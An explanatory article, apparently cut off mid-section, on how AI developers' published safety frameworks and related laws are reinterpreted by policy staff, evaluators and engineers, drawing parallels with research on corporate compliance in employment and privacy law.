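# How AI safety commitments are reinterpreted as they pass into engineering practice

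## What an AI safety commitment is and how it reaches engineers

An AI safety commitment is a published statement of what an AI developer will or will not do under stated conditions. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon until safeguards prevent that use. Some commitments are voluntary, while others are now required by laws in California, New York and the European Union. A commitment is a few sentences of text that someone has to turn into tests, software controls and a decision about whether to launch. Most of that work happens inside the company, where outsiders see little of it.

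### Safety frameworks and the laws that refer to them

Developers put most of these commitments into a safety framework, a published document that links dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards the developer promises. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires more safeguards. Eight give conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

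The best-known frameworks come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company has rewritten several times, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), for its hacking ability.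 It was already rewriting the framework by then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is based on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company added a set of "tracked" levels in April 2026. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that update improved the document but left it dependent on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

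Legislators then built on these documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Its voluntary code of practice details how to do this, for instance by defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace all three laws to the companies' own frameworks. This pattern resembles what the sociologist Lauren Edelman called legal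 endogeneity, in which organizations shape the content of the law that regulates them.

As a result, a company may now have two safety documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is written to meet Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework remains the company's own policy. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework* starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document. Someone therefore has to specify which document a commitment is in before an engineer can work out what it means.

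### The chain from text to practice

A commitment passes through roughly eight steps before it reaches a running model. Companies divide the work differently, but these are the usual steps.

| Step | Question | Who usually answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the commitment apply to this model and this use? | Policy staff and lawyers, with an internal safety group for unclear cases |
| Threshold | What level of ability counts as dangerous? | Policy staff and subject experts, with the safety group's approval |
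| Test | Which measurable task stands in for that ability? | Evaluation teams |
| Judgement | Do the results mean that the model has crossed the threshold? | The safety group or a designated officer |
| Safeguard | Which control satisfies the promise, and how well must it work? | Security and product engineers, with the safety group as judge |
| Sign-off | Does the model launch? | The chief executive, sometimes with the board |
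| Report | What does the public learn? | Technical authors, lawyers and executives |
| Revision | Should the text itself change? | Executives and the board, with lawyers where the text serves a statute |

OpenAI's framework is unusually explicit about who is responsible for what. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers AI agents deployed only internally, for use by OpenAI's own staff, if they represent a substantial jump in capability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the framework applies in ambiguous cases. It also approves the threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm) behind each threshold.

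Testing is the first step that ties a commitment's wording to a number. An evaluation team can't directly test whether a chatbot would enable an amateur to make a weapon, so it uses a proxy test, a measurable task that stands in for that capability. Each of OpenAI's automated tests has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the capability level the commitment describes. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by outside experts, check the automated results. The quality of the testing depends on the people who run it, and even their place in the company can be unclear to outsiders. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

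The Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the results and makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score alone does not decide the outcome. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise says its assessments end in explicit determinations of whether a risk is acceptable.

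If the model crosses the threshold, engineers have to build safeguards. Under OpenAI's procedure, they list the plausible ways the harm could happen, match each to a safeguard, then choose how to measure the safeguard and how well it must perform. These choices have costs that are not in the original commitment. The monitoring that OpenAI made compulsory in August 2026 for its most capable training runs adds about 20 percent to the computing they need, Constantin reported. An engineer deciding whether to monitor everything or only a sample is therefore also deciding how much to spend on computing.

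Executives are responsible for sign-off at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can choose some of the company's directors, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

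The companies then report to the public. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major launches, with redactions it considers necessary. Anthropic's own specialists draft its Risk Reports, and the same two executives approve them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) opens with a list of changes to the policy since the previous report, so readers can at least see that the standard has changed. Williams and Freund still describe the company as "grading its own homework", because independent review is required only under narrow conditions.

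OpenAI has different procedures for revising its two documents. Changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the Safety Advisory Group and then to the chief executive. The legal department is responsible for overseeing updates to the Frontier Governance Framework and working out which ones the company needs. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

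The same few people have roles at several points along this chain. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes amendments, approves launches, receives reports of non-compliance and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Combining these roles is a sensible way to get consistent answers, but the person who reads a clause generously may also be the one who approves the launch that depends on that reading. Anthropic has some checks on this. Staff can report a suspected violation to an executive outside the officer's reporting line, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its procedures, though not whether the results were safe.

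### What can happen to a clause on the way

A clause in an AI safety commitment might read, "We will not release a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own unless effective monitoring is in place."

The policy team first defines "release" as giving access to anyone outside the company. The evaluation team counts a model as able to carry out a serious attack if it takes over a simulated office network, without human help, in at least 3 of 20 attempts. Engineers count monitoring as effective if a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into harmless and suspicious) reads every conversation and alerts a person within ten minutes. None of these details are in the clause. Filling in what a commitment leaves open, without lowering what it demands, is called specification.

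Now suppose that a month before launch, the model succeeds 5 times out of 20. Someone suggests that a "serious" attack must mean one on a network as well defended as a bank's, where the model fails. Or a lawyer suggests that a "preview" for ten thousand paying customers isn't a release. Both readings are examples of dilution, which means lowering what a commitment requires, either by reinterpreting its text, as here, or by changing it.

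Suppose instead that the company launches with full monitoring. In spring, engineers exempt one product because the classifier slows it down. In summer, the company ships a new coding tool on servers that nobody has connected to the classifier. Staff start leaving night-time alerts until morning. By winter the classifier checks only 60 percent of conversations, though nobody decided to reduce its coverage to that level. This is drift, a gap between commitment and practice that grows through small decisions that nobody presents as changes.

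The company could also make an open revision, which is a change to the text that it announces and explains. For example, it could announce that from next month it will monitor only customers whose identity it has not verified. This would dilute the clause, but an open revision can also strengthen one, for instance by extending monitoring to the company's own staff. Announcing a change is valuable because it lets people object, but it doesn't make a diluted clause any stronger.

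A breach is conduct that fails the commitment on every reasonable reading. The company would commit one if it released, without any monitoring, a model that had taken over the network in 18 of 20 attempts. Drift can also become a breach if exemptions accumulate until the classifier reads almost nothing.

People are most likely to disagree in good faith about whether a reinterpretation is specification or dilution. The clause doesn't specify whether 3 out of 20 was the right bar or 10 would have been enough. The fairest baseline is probably what an informed reader would have taken the promise to mean on the day the company published it. It also helps if the team sets the bar before it sees the model's score, because it then has less opportunity to choose a bar that the model happens to miss.

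### Why someone always has to interpret

Developers cannot avoid interpreting their commitments, because they write thresholds for models that don't exist yet, so an act of interpretation is not always a warning sign. Anthropic concedes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI's biological threshold depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021, and someone has to decide how much help is meaningful.

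Ordinary ambiguity adds to this. One Anthropic threshold referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one. On the policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and said it meant the pace. Doubling researchers' productivity need not double the pace of progress, so the threshold is probably harder to reach under Anthropic's reading, and a suspicious reader could call the clarification a dilution. Anthropic says it did not significantly change the substance. Which description is right depends on what the original sentence meant, which was unclear.

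A company could write its thresholds as test scores. METR notes that xAI and Magic, two other AI developers, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. A test score settles whether a model has reached the threshold, but people can still disagree about whether the benchmark measures the danger. That disagreement becomes harder to resolve as models improve and older tests no longer distinguish between them.

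Interpretation can also make a commitment stricter. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish that a model has it. The company says it has therefore treated models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. The commitment's text did not settle how to treat such models, and this reading led to more safeguards.

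## How organizations reshape the laws that govern them

Companies were interpreting vague rules about their own conduct long before anyone wrote an AI safety framework. Researchers have studied the results most closely in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating by race, religion, sex and a few other characteristics. But Congress didn't clearly define discrimination, as the management research podcast Talking About Organizations explains in its episode *Organizations and Law*. Employers had to decide for themselves what counted as compliance, and over the next 35 years judges increasingly accepted their answer.

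In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) draws on studies she had been publishing since 1990 to describe how this happened, a process she calls legal endogeneity. Employment researchers had thousands of court opinions and annual counts of who held which jobs, which researchers on AI commitments mostly lack.

### From a vague statute to a court ruling

The process starts with an ambiguous law. According to *Legal Rational Myths* (1996), a review of research on law and organizations, the ambiguity usually results from corporate lobbying, which tends to weaken strong wording. Laws aimed at organizations also tend to regulate procedure more than results, with weak enforcement and little feedback on what counts as compliance. In 1970, for example, an employer often couldn't look up whether a promotion system was legal.

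Employers asked personnel managers, lawyers and consultants how much legal danger they faced and what would reduce it. Some of these advisers had something to sell. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review essay on Edelman's book, describes human resources managers and diversity experts exaggerating the risk so that firms would buy more compliance measures. This pushed firms to do more than the statute demanded, at least on paper.

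Most of what firms added was visible from outside, such as an equal opportunity office, a written policy or a complaint procedure. Edelman calls these symbolic structures because they signal attention to the law whether or not they change who gets hired. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) notes that no equal opportunity statute explicitly required any of them. Firms seem to have copied one another. In Edelman's early studies, cited in *Legal Rational Myths*, the more organizations already had such structures, the faster others adopted them.

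Managers then ran the new offices and procedures according to their own priorities, a stage Edelman calls managerialization. An employee who believed her company had passed her over because of her sex might take its complaints office as a sign that it obeyed the law, and if she hired a lawyer, the lawyer might take the office as a sign that she would lose. Dobbin reports that Edelman's data show plaintiffs' lawyers advising clients to drop their suits once the employer's side points to its diversity programs. Judges never examine the programs in those cases.

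In the cases that did reach court, judges gradually gave more weight to the structures employers had set up. Dobbin traces this change for harassment grievance procedures, an idea that began in personnel departments. Judges at first mentioned the procedures in an occasional decision, then began to call them relevant without treating them as an excuse. In two rulings in 1998, the Supreme Court accepted them as part of an employer's defence. The rulings gave employers a legal reason to set up a grievance procedure, even one that their staff were afraid to use.

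### How managers absorb a legal duty

Managerialization means recasting legal duties in terms of management goals and routines. Edelman distinguishes four forms of it.

Companies often handle disputes internally. A manager who receives a complaint about racism usually wants the team to work smoothly again, so the manager may treat it as a personality conflict and resolve it with a transfer or an apology. That may even suit the person who complained. But nobody has decided whether the company broke the law, and other employees learn nothing from the case.

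An organization that contracts out legal risk changes who bears the cost without changing its conduct. An employer can buy insurance against discrimination suits, or require staff to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court.

Managers also reframe the law's aims in their own vocabulary. Krieger and colleagues give the example of "diversity management", which replaced talk of discrimination in many companies. The new term covered diversity of dress style as well as race, so a company could improve on the new measure without doing anything about the discrimination that Congress wanted to address.

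Decoupling, the separation of formal rules from daily work, has the longest history as an idea, going back to *Institutionalized Organizations*, a 1977 essay by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as proper, and having them brings legitimacy. Following the structures to the letter can interfere with the work, so organizations keep the two apart and avoid inspecting too closely. Meyer and Rowan called the mutual trust that makes this possible a "logic of confidence". *Legal Rational Myths* notes that the phrase suggests both public confidence and a confidence trick.

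Decoupling doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) gives an example from universities, where departments advertise vacancies openly but chairs still ask their friends for leads. People keep to old routines because they have too much information to handle, or because the old ways have come to matter to them. When everyone shares responsibility for a new goal but it is nobody's main job, production targets tend to take priority. Decoupling can develop gradually, or it can exist from the first day if a company creates a compliance office and gives it no authority.

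### What the surveys and court records show

Edelman's 1992 study, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, used a nationwide survey of 346 organizations to model when employers created offices and rules in response to civil rights law. She found that employers first responded by adding formal structures that served as visible signs of compliance. The study is good evidence that these symbolic structures spread, but much weaker evidence about whether they had any practical effect, because we can't tell from the date an office was created what it did afterward.

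*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, drawn by taking every fiftieth opinion in date order. Law students with at least 100 hours of training checked each opinion for 45 kinds of organizational structure, including anti-harassment policies and evaluation procedures. They recorded whether the judge mentioned each structure, treated it as relevant, or deferred to it.

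In this research, a judge defers only when they treat a structure as evidence that the employer didn't discriminate, either without examining whether the structure was adequate or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court held it against a dismissed employee that he hadn't used the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless". In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), employees were supposed to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged this flaw in the company's policy, but remarked that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

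Other judges examined employers' policies more closely. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), an employer said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives. The court found that the company had often not applied the rule to men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the woman. The researchers did not classify a case as deference if the court made even a minimal examination of this kind, so they regard their counts as a lower bound.

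Deference became more common over time. District judges deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, the researchers found no deference before 1980 and a rate of almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power, and when the legal theory required them to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intent.

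Krieger and colleagues used the same sample to ask whether employees were more likely to lose when judges deferred. Employees won at least a partial victory in 43 percent of the opinions. Other things equal, the odds of such a victory were about two thirds lower for each structure a judge deferred to. The reduction was nearly the same for each structure a judge examined and found adequate, but judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

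A judge who had already decided for the employer might cite the grievance procedure afterwards as a convenient reason. Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that written opinions can't rule this out, but they checked for it in two ways. The association did not weaken when the analysis accounted for judges' politics, as it should have if conservative judges were using structures as an excuse, and it was strongest among liberal judges. It was also just as large in 450 rulings on employers' requests to win without a trial, where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. The researchers conclude that most deference is a mental shortcut and that few judges use it as a deliberate strategy. This seems plausible, though a judge can also decide first without noticing.

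The coding measures only whether judges examined employers' procedures. Some of the employers they deferred to presumably had procedures that worked well, so a 35 percent deference rate doesn't mean that judges were wrong 35 percent of the time.

### Which structures changed the workforce

Kalev and colleagues directly measured whether such structures worked. They matched the annual workforce reports that private employers send to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission with a survey of when each workplace had adopted seven kinds of program. The data cover 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They compared each workplace before and after adoption, adjusting for changes that affected all employers in a given year.

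The table gives the estimated change in each group's share of management jobs. A dash means that the researchers found no statistically significant change.

| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +14% | +30% | +10% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +9% | +14% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +8% | – | +4% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
| Networking | +7% | – | −10% |
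| Diversity evaluations of managers | +5% | – | −8% |
| Diversity training | – | −6% | – |

These are percentages of small numbers. In the average workplace that adopted a diversity committee, the committee raised black women's share of management jobs from about 1.4 to 1.8 percent. "Management" also covers every job above first-line supervisor, so the results don't show whether anyone became an executive.

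Still, results varied widely by program. The broadest gains came from committees, dedicated staff and affirmative action plans, which put a particular person or group in charge of progress. Training was the most popular program that the federal government didn't require of any employer. By 2002 it was about twice as common as diversity committees, though it did almost nothing for the groups it was supposed to help.

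The same program could also have different effects at different employers. Among employers without federal contracts, the odds that a manager was a white woman or a black woman fell by roughly a tenth after diversity training began. Federal contractors are subject to affirmative action rules and typically make someone responsible for complying with them. Among contractors, training preceded a rise of about a tenth in the odds for white women and a slightly smaller one for black men. Holding a federal contract did not by itself raise the odds for any of these groups. But the odds rose for all three after an employer faced a discrimination lawsuit, and for white women and black men after a federal compliance review.

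Employers chose which programs to adopt, so some of these differences may reflect the kind of employer that chose each program. The researchers got similar results when they reran the analysis using only the workplaces that adopted a given program at some point. This makes the findings more credible, but they are still observational.

### Where the theory is open to dispute

These results count against reading the theory as a claim that compliance structures are always empty. A diversity committee can look like a symbolic structure and still change who gets promoted. Structures can also work indirectly. Kalev and colleagues cite an earlier study by Edelman and Stephen Petterson in which equal opportunity departments had no direct effect on diversity but expanded recruitment programs that did. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, part of a 2019 symposium on Edelman's book, lists as an open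 question the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective.

The reply is that the theory concerns how structures survive. Dobbin co-wrote the 2006 study, so he knows that some structures work. In his review he grants that symbolic measures sometimes promote opportunity, but argues that firms keep them because they succeed in court. If judges give the same credit to a committee and a training video, an employer has no legal reason to prefer the committee. This reply is convincing, but it narrows the theory. The narrower theory explains why ineffective structures persist, but gives no reason to assume that a particular structure is ineffective.

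Routine is also hard to separate from intent and power. Edelman's account emphasizes legitimacy and shared ideas about good management, which can produce empty compliance without anyone planning it. A more cynical reader would say that executives wanted cheap protection from lawsuits and got it. Kalev and colleagues have one piece of evidence against the cynical reading. If commitment made the difference, programs should have worked better at firms that adopted them before they became fashionable, and they didn't. Dobbin, however, describes corporate defence lawyers using a strategy that takes money, settling the cases that might set precedents for workers and fighting the ones that might set precedents for employers. Judges' greater deference when plaintiffs lack clout also points to power. Routine probably operates alongside intent and power, in proportions that nobody has measured. The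 mix matters for remedies, since reminding a well-meaning manager of a forgotten rule helps with routine but does little against a deliberate plan.

Dobbin reports that scholars have applied the theory outside civil rights law, to insider trading, prison rape and restaurant hygiene. He also cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Corporations proposed new ethics codes and regulators endorsed them, but the consultants hired to write the codes had produced generic guidelines "with no teeth". These examples suggest that the process isn't confined to discrimination, but Dobbin gives no figures for them. Civil rights law may still be a special case, because it relies heavily on individual employees suing companies that have far more money, and many cases depend on proving a state of mind. The employment studies remain the strongest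 evidence, and privacy law is the closest comparison for technology companies.

### What the theory predicts for AI developers

*Let's Talk* (2019), another essay from the symposium, argues that Edelman's theory fits financial regulation very well. It identifies three conditions that favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries (professionals who interpret rules for the organizations that must follow them).

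AI safety commitments meet all three conditions. A promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is about as open to interpretation as a ban on discrimination that doesn't define the term. The text reaches engineers through policy staff, lawyers and evaluation teams. Measuring outcomes is the hardest part. An employer's workforce can be counted every year, which let Kalev and colleagues compare the effects of committees and training courses. Safety frameworks address rare catastrophes, so a company that kept its promises badly could have the same record for years as one that kept them well.

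If the theory carries over, it predicts that companies will adopt safety frameworks, safety committees and risk reports when their peers do, whether or not their own models have become more dangerous, and that these practices will spread faster than evidence that they reduce risk. It also predicts that companies will settle on interpretations of ambiguous clauses that fit their existing launch schedules and budgets. The word "safety" would come to include things that are easier to improve, such as fewer rude answers. Regulators and judges would increasingly treat a published framework as a sign of safe conduct without examining it, which would matter more now that statutes refer to these documents.

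In the employment studies, judges deferred most on things they couldn't observe. Some AI safeguards are easy to observe. Anyone with access to a classifier, for example, can test how many dangerous requests it misses. Deference should therefore be lower for classifiers than for claims about a company's safety culture or an executive's judgement. The studies also suggest that commitments should hold better when a named person has the authority to enforce them and someone outside the company checks compliance. Both predictions extrapolate from employment to AI, so they deserve less confidence than the employment findings.

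It would count against the theory if, in a representative set of interpretive decisions, companies chose the stricter reading at least as often as the looser one, including when the stricter reading delayed a launch or required a lot of computing. It would also count against the theory if safeguards worked equally well with and without outside scrutiny, or if regulators routinely tested whether safeguards were adequate and rejected frameworks that looked fine on paper. Researchers could code the regulators' decisions much as the law students coded court opinions, by recording whether the official examined the safeguard at all before relying on it.

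Researchers would have to decide in advance how to tell a strict reading from a symbolic one. Otherwise a supporter of the theory could dismiss every strict reading as a subtler symbolic one, and no evidence could count against the theory. OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold when it can't show that the model is under it, which would count as a strict reading. So far this is a single case, and OpenAI chose to publish it. A fair count would also need to include readings that companies kept internal.

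## What happened to privacy and hiring-algorithm rules inside companies

Privacy is the closest precedent for AI safety commitments because both depend on engineers. An employer can meet many of its employment-law duties with written policies and personnel decisions, but privacy duties usually require software as well. If a company promises that a message will disappear after ten seconds, an engineer has to write code that deletes it.

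Part of the resemblance is legal. The United States had no general federal privacy statute in the 2010s, so the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, relied on its power to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, including broken privacy promises. One of its cases concerned Snapchat, an app marketed on the promise that pictures and videos would vanish within seconds. Until October 2013, the app stored videos in an unprotected part of the recipient's phone, where the recipient could find and copy them, as the law professor Ari Waldman recounts in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018).

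### How privacy shrank on its way to engineers

Waldman studied what had become of "privacy by design", the idea that engineers should build privacy protections into a product from the start. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, he interviewed nearly 80 technologists and wrote up the interviews with those who had worked at technology companies, from start-ups to Google and Facebook. He also interviewed 14 lawyers at private firms.

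Many of the engineers had no working definition of privacy. Most of those who did either thought it meant telling users what would happen to their data, so they could decide whether to use the product, or equated it with security. Nine said it meant encryption. Notice and encryption both protect people to some extent, but a company can encrypt everything it holds, disclose everything in a policy nobody reads, and still collect far more than its users expect.

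Lawyers helped narrow the meaning of privacy. Almost all of those Waldman interviewed defined it as notice and choice, which was a fair reading of American law at the time. One said she wrote privacy policies for the FTC because "They are the only people who read them." Few lawyers talked to their clients' engineering leads about how a product used data. Most got that information from in-house counsel or the chief technology officer.

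Google's privacy team seems to have narrowed the idea of privacy further. Former employees told Waldman that the team mostly wanted to know whether anyone could hack a product. The team was supposed to work alongside designers but often acted as a separate department that cleared products at the end. One engineer remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead."

Engineers decided the rest, usually by intuition and under deadline. Eleven interviewees remembered privacy coming up only when they joined the company, in one case during a five-minute talk. Several had never met a privacy specialist at work. One programmer said privacy "didn't get done" because it was one of a thousand things he had to do and wasn't essential to the company's success.

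Waldman's *Industry Unbound* gives executives a larger part than these accounts, in which nobody sets out to lower the standard. The book draws on nearly four years of fieldwork, including interviews, surveys, observation of design work and reviews of internal procedures. Executives set privacy teams' agendas, moved money away from the teams and put privacy advocates in reporting lines where they had little influence. Senior lawyers settled on narrow definitions of privacy and gave their subordinates few chances to object.

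Many of the privacy staff sincerely wanted to protect users. But their assignments repeatedly involved notice or security, and over time they came to think that privacy law required just that. Waldman calls the result "something more dangerous than mere bad faith". If he's right, a company could replace its privacy staff with more committed people and get much the same products.

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman connects this to Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, arguing that people mistake toothless trainings, audits and paper trails for compliance with the law. He told Axios in *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) that such measures were "really just window dressing". That is too sweeping as a general rule, since some structures that looked symbolic in the employment studies did change who got promoted. Waldman's interviews can't show how common the problem was. He found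 about a third of his interviewees through referrals from earlier ones, and he says they don't represent all technologists or lawyers. His work is good evidence that the narrowing happened and how, but it doesn't compare products before and after a privacy program.

### Privacy officers who went further than the law

The main contrary evidence comes from Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's 2015 book *Privacy on the Ground*, which Waldman summarises. They interviewed chief privacy officers in the United States and several European countries. The American and German officers aimed to do much more than the statutes required. They asked what customers would expect and spoke of privacy as a matter of trust. Some thought that notice and consent, which the lawyers Waldman studied treated as the whole of privacy, were of limited use when a company continually reanalysed its data.

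Open-ended law seems to have helped corporate privacy officers. The FTC never had a fixed list of "unfair or deceptive" practices, and it gradually extended the phrase from broken promises to a wider range of conduct, so privacy officers had to follow its latest cases and guess what it would do next. State laws that required companies to disclose data breaches made failures public, and journalists and campaigners paid attention. Some officers had their jobs because the FTC had taken action against their employers.

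This is a problem for any simple version of legal endogeneity, in which vague law leads to symbolic compliance, because these officers used the same vagueness to argue for doing more. The outcome may depend on who decides what the law means. A company that picks the most convenient reading takes a legal risk if a regulator keeps bringing cases, but no legal risk if nobody does.

Bamberger and Mulligan also describe how the more successful privacy officers worked. They had access to the chief executive and the board. They made senior executives responsible for privacy in their own business units, and some placed trained staff inside the units to spot problems early. Some companies added privacy checkpoints to the design process.

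Waldman doesn't dispute this, but thinks the officers' vision had not yet reached the people who design products. But the two studies didn't interview officers and engineers from matched companies, so part of the gap could reflect differences between companies. Officers may also have described their own work too favorably, and engineers may not have known about protections that someone else built.

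The studies agree more than they first appear to. Waldman reports that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at building privacy into design. Google is a difficult case for both studies, because enforcement got its attention but did not determine how it responded. The FTC acted against it in 2011 for misleading users of its social network Buzz, yet former staff still described box-checking reviews. One recalled that Google told its staff not to let such a thing happen again, mainly because it needed users to keep sharing data.

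A later survey by Prybylo and colleagues, of 362 members of software teams in 23 countries, casts some doubt on privacy officers as a remedy. *From Regulation to Engineering* (Ayalon, Toch and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey's finding that developers were more confident in their company's privacy measures if it had a chief privacy officer, but that privacy outcomes were no better. An officer who reassures colleagues without changing products is close to what Edelman meant by a symbolic structure.

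### What links a law to a developer's habits

Ayalon and colleagues tried to measure how law affects practice through an online survey of 156 American developers between March and June 2020. They studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018 and requires data protection by design. About 60 percent of the developers worked for organizations that operated only in North America. For most of these developers, the GDPR was probably an influence from abroad that did not directly bind their employer.

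The survey covered how much the GDPR had mattered, what the developers thought an information system should do for privacy, and how often they used practices such as restricting access to personal data. It also measured "organizational privacy climate", meaning what developers believe their organization expects of them on privacy, with questions such as whether management made sincere efforts to protect users' data.

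The researchers then estimated how strongly each measure was associated with the others, holding the rest of the model constant. A value of 0.5 means that developers who scored one standard deviation higher on the first measure scored half a standard deviation higher on the second.

| From | To | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived importance of the GDPR | Privacy practices | 0.70 |
| Perceived importance of the GDPR | Privacy climate | 0.46 |
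| Perceived importance of the GDPR | Developers' attitudes | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Privacy climate | Developers' attitudes | 0.41 |
| Privacy climate | Privacy practices | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Developers' attitudes | Privacy practices | 0.35 |

Developers who took the GDPR seriously used more privacy practices. The law was linked to developers' attitudes only through the climate at work, and that climate was linked to their practices only through their attitudes. The researchers conclude that a company that treats a law purely as a compliance exercise may not change how its developers think, and they expect the same of the EU AI Act.

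The sizes of these links deserve more attention than the researchers give them. Multiplying the links from law to climate to attitudes to practices gives 0.46 × 0.41 × 0.35, or about 0.07. The direct link from law to practices is ten times as large. If the model is right, most of the GDPR's association with practice did not come through changes in attitudes.

Even the direct link is probably inflated, because one of the questions about the GDPR's importance was whether the organization now collected less personal information, which is itself a privacy practice. The developers also reported their own behaviour at a single point in time, so the study can't establish cause and effect. 43 percent said they occasionally or often collected as much personal data as possible in case they needed it later. The practice score excluded this behaviour because it measured something different from adding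 protections. That makes statistical sense, but it means the score misses restraint in collecting data, where privacy conflicts most directly with a company's business.

Caring about privacy doesn't guarantee skill at protecting it either. Ayalon and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Horstmann and others, who gave 30 professional developers explicit privacy prompts and access to a privacy expert. Most of the resulting software still didn't comply with the GDPR. Other researchers have found that companies depend on "go-betweens" who understand both the law and the code. Privacy engineers would be the obvious candidates, but Samarin, Narla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 of them in the United States and found that their own role was still loosely defined.

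### What responsible-AI staff can change

Since about 2018, technology companies have hired people to work on the fairness, transparency and safety of their AI products, a field usually called responsible AI. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 of these workers from eight companies between February and July 2023. The title plays on "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the least a company can launch.

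These employees were fairly good at getting their procedures adopted. They added reviews to the release process alongside the existing privacy and security reviews, and built fairness measurements into the tools that engineers already used. At some companies, senior leaders read the resulting documents closely enough to ask whether a product team had cherry-picked its data.

Ethics staff had much less say over fixing problems than over measuring them. Measuring a problem requires little of a product team, but fixing it can mean losing a feature or missing a launch date. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined release procedures, brought in three months before a major launch, remembered the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." In another case, ethics staff wanted to block certain sensitive uses of a generative AI product. The product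 team refused because it considered the feature a selling point, but it accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

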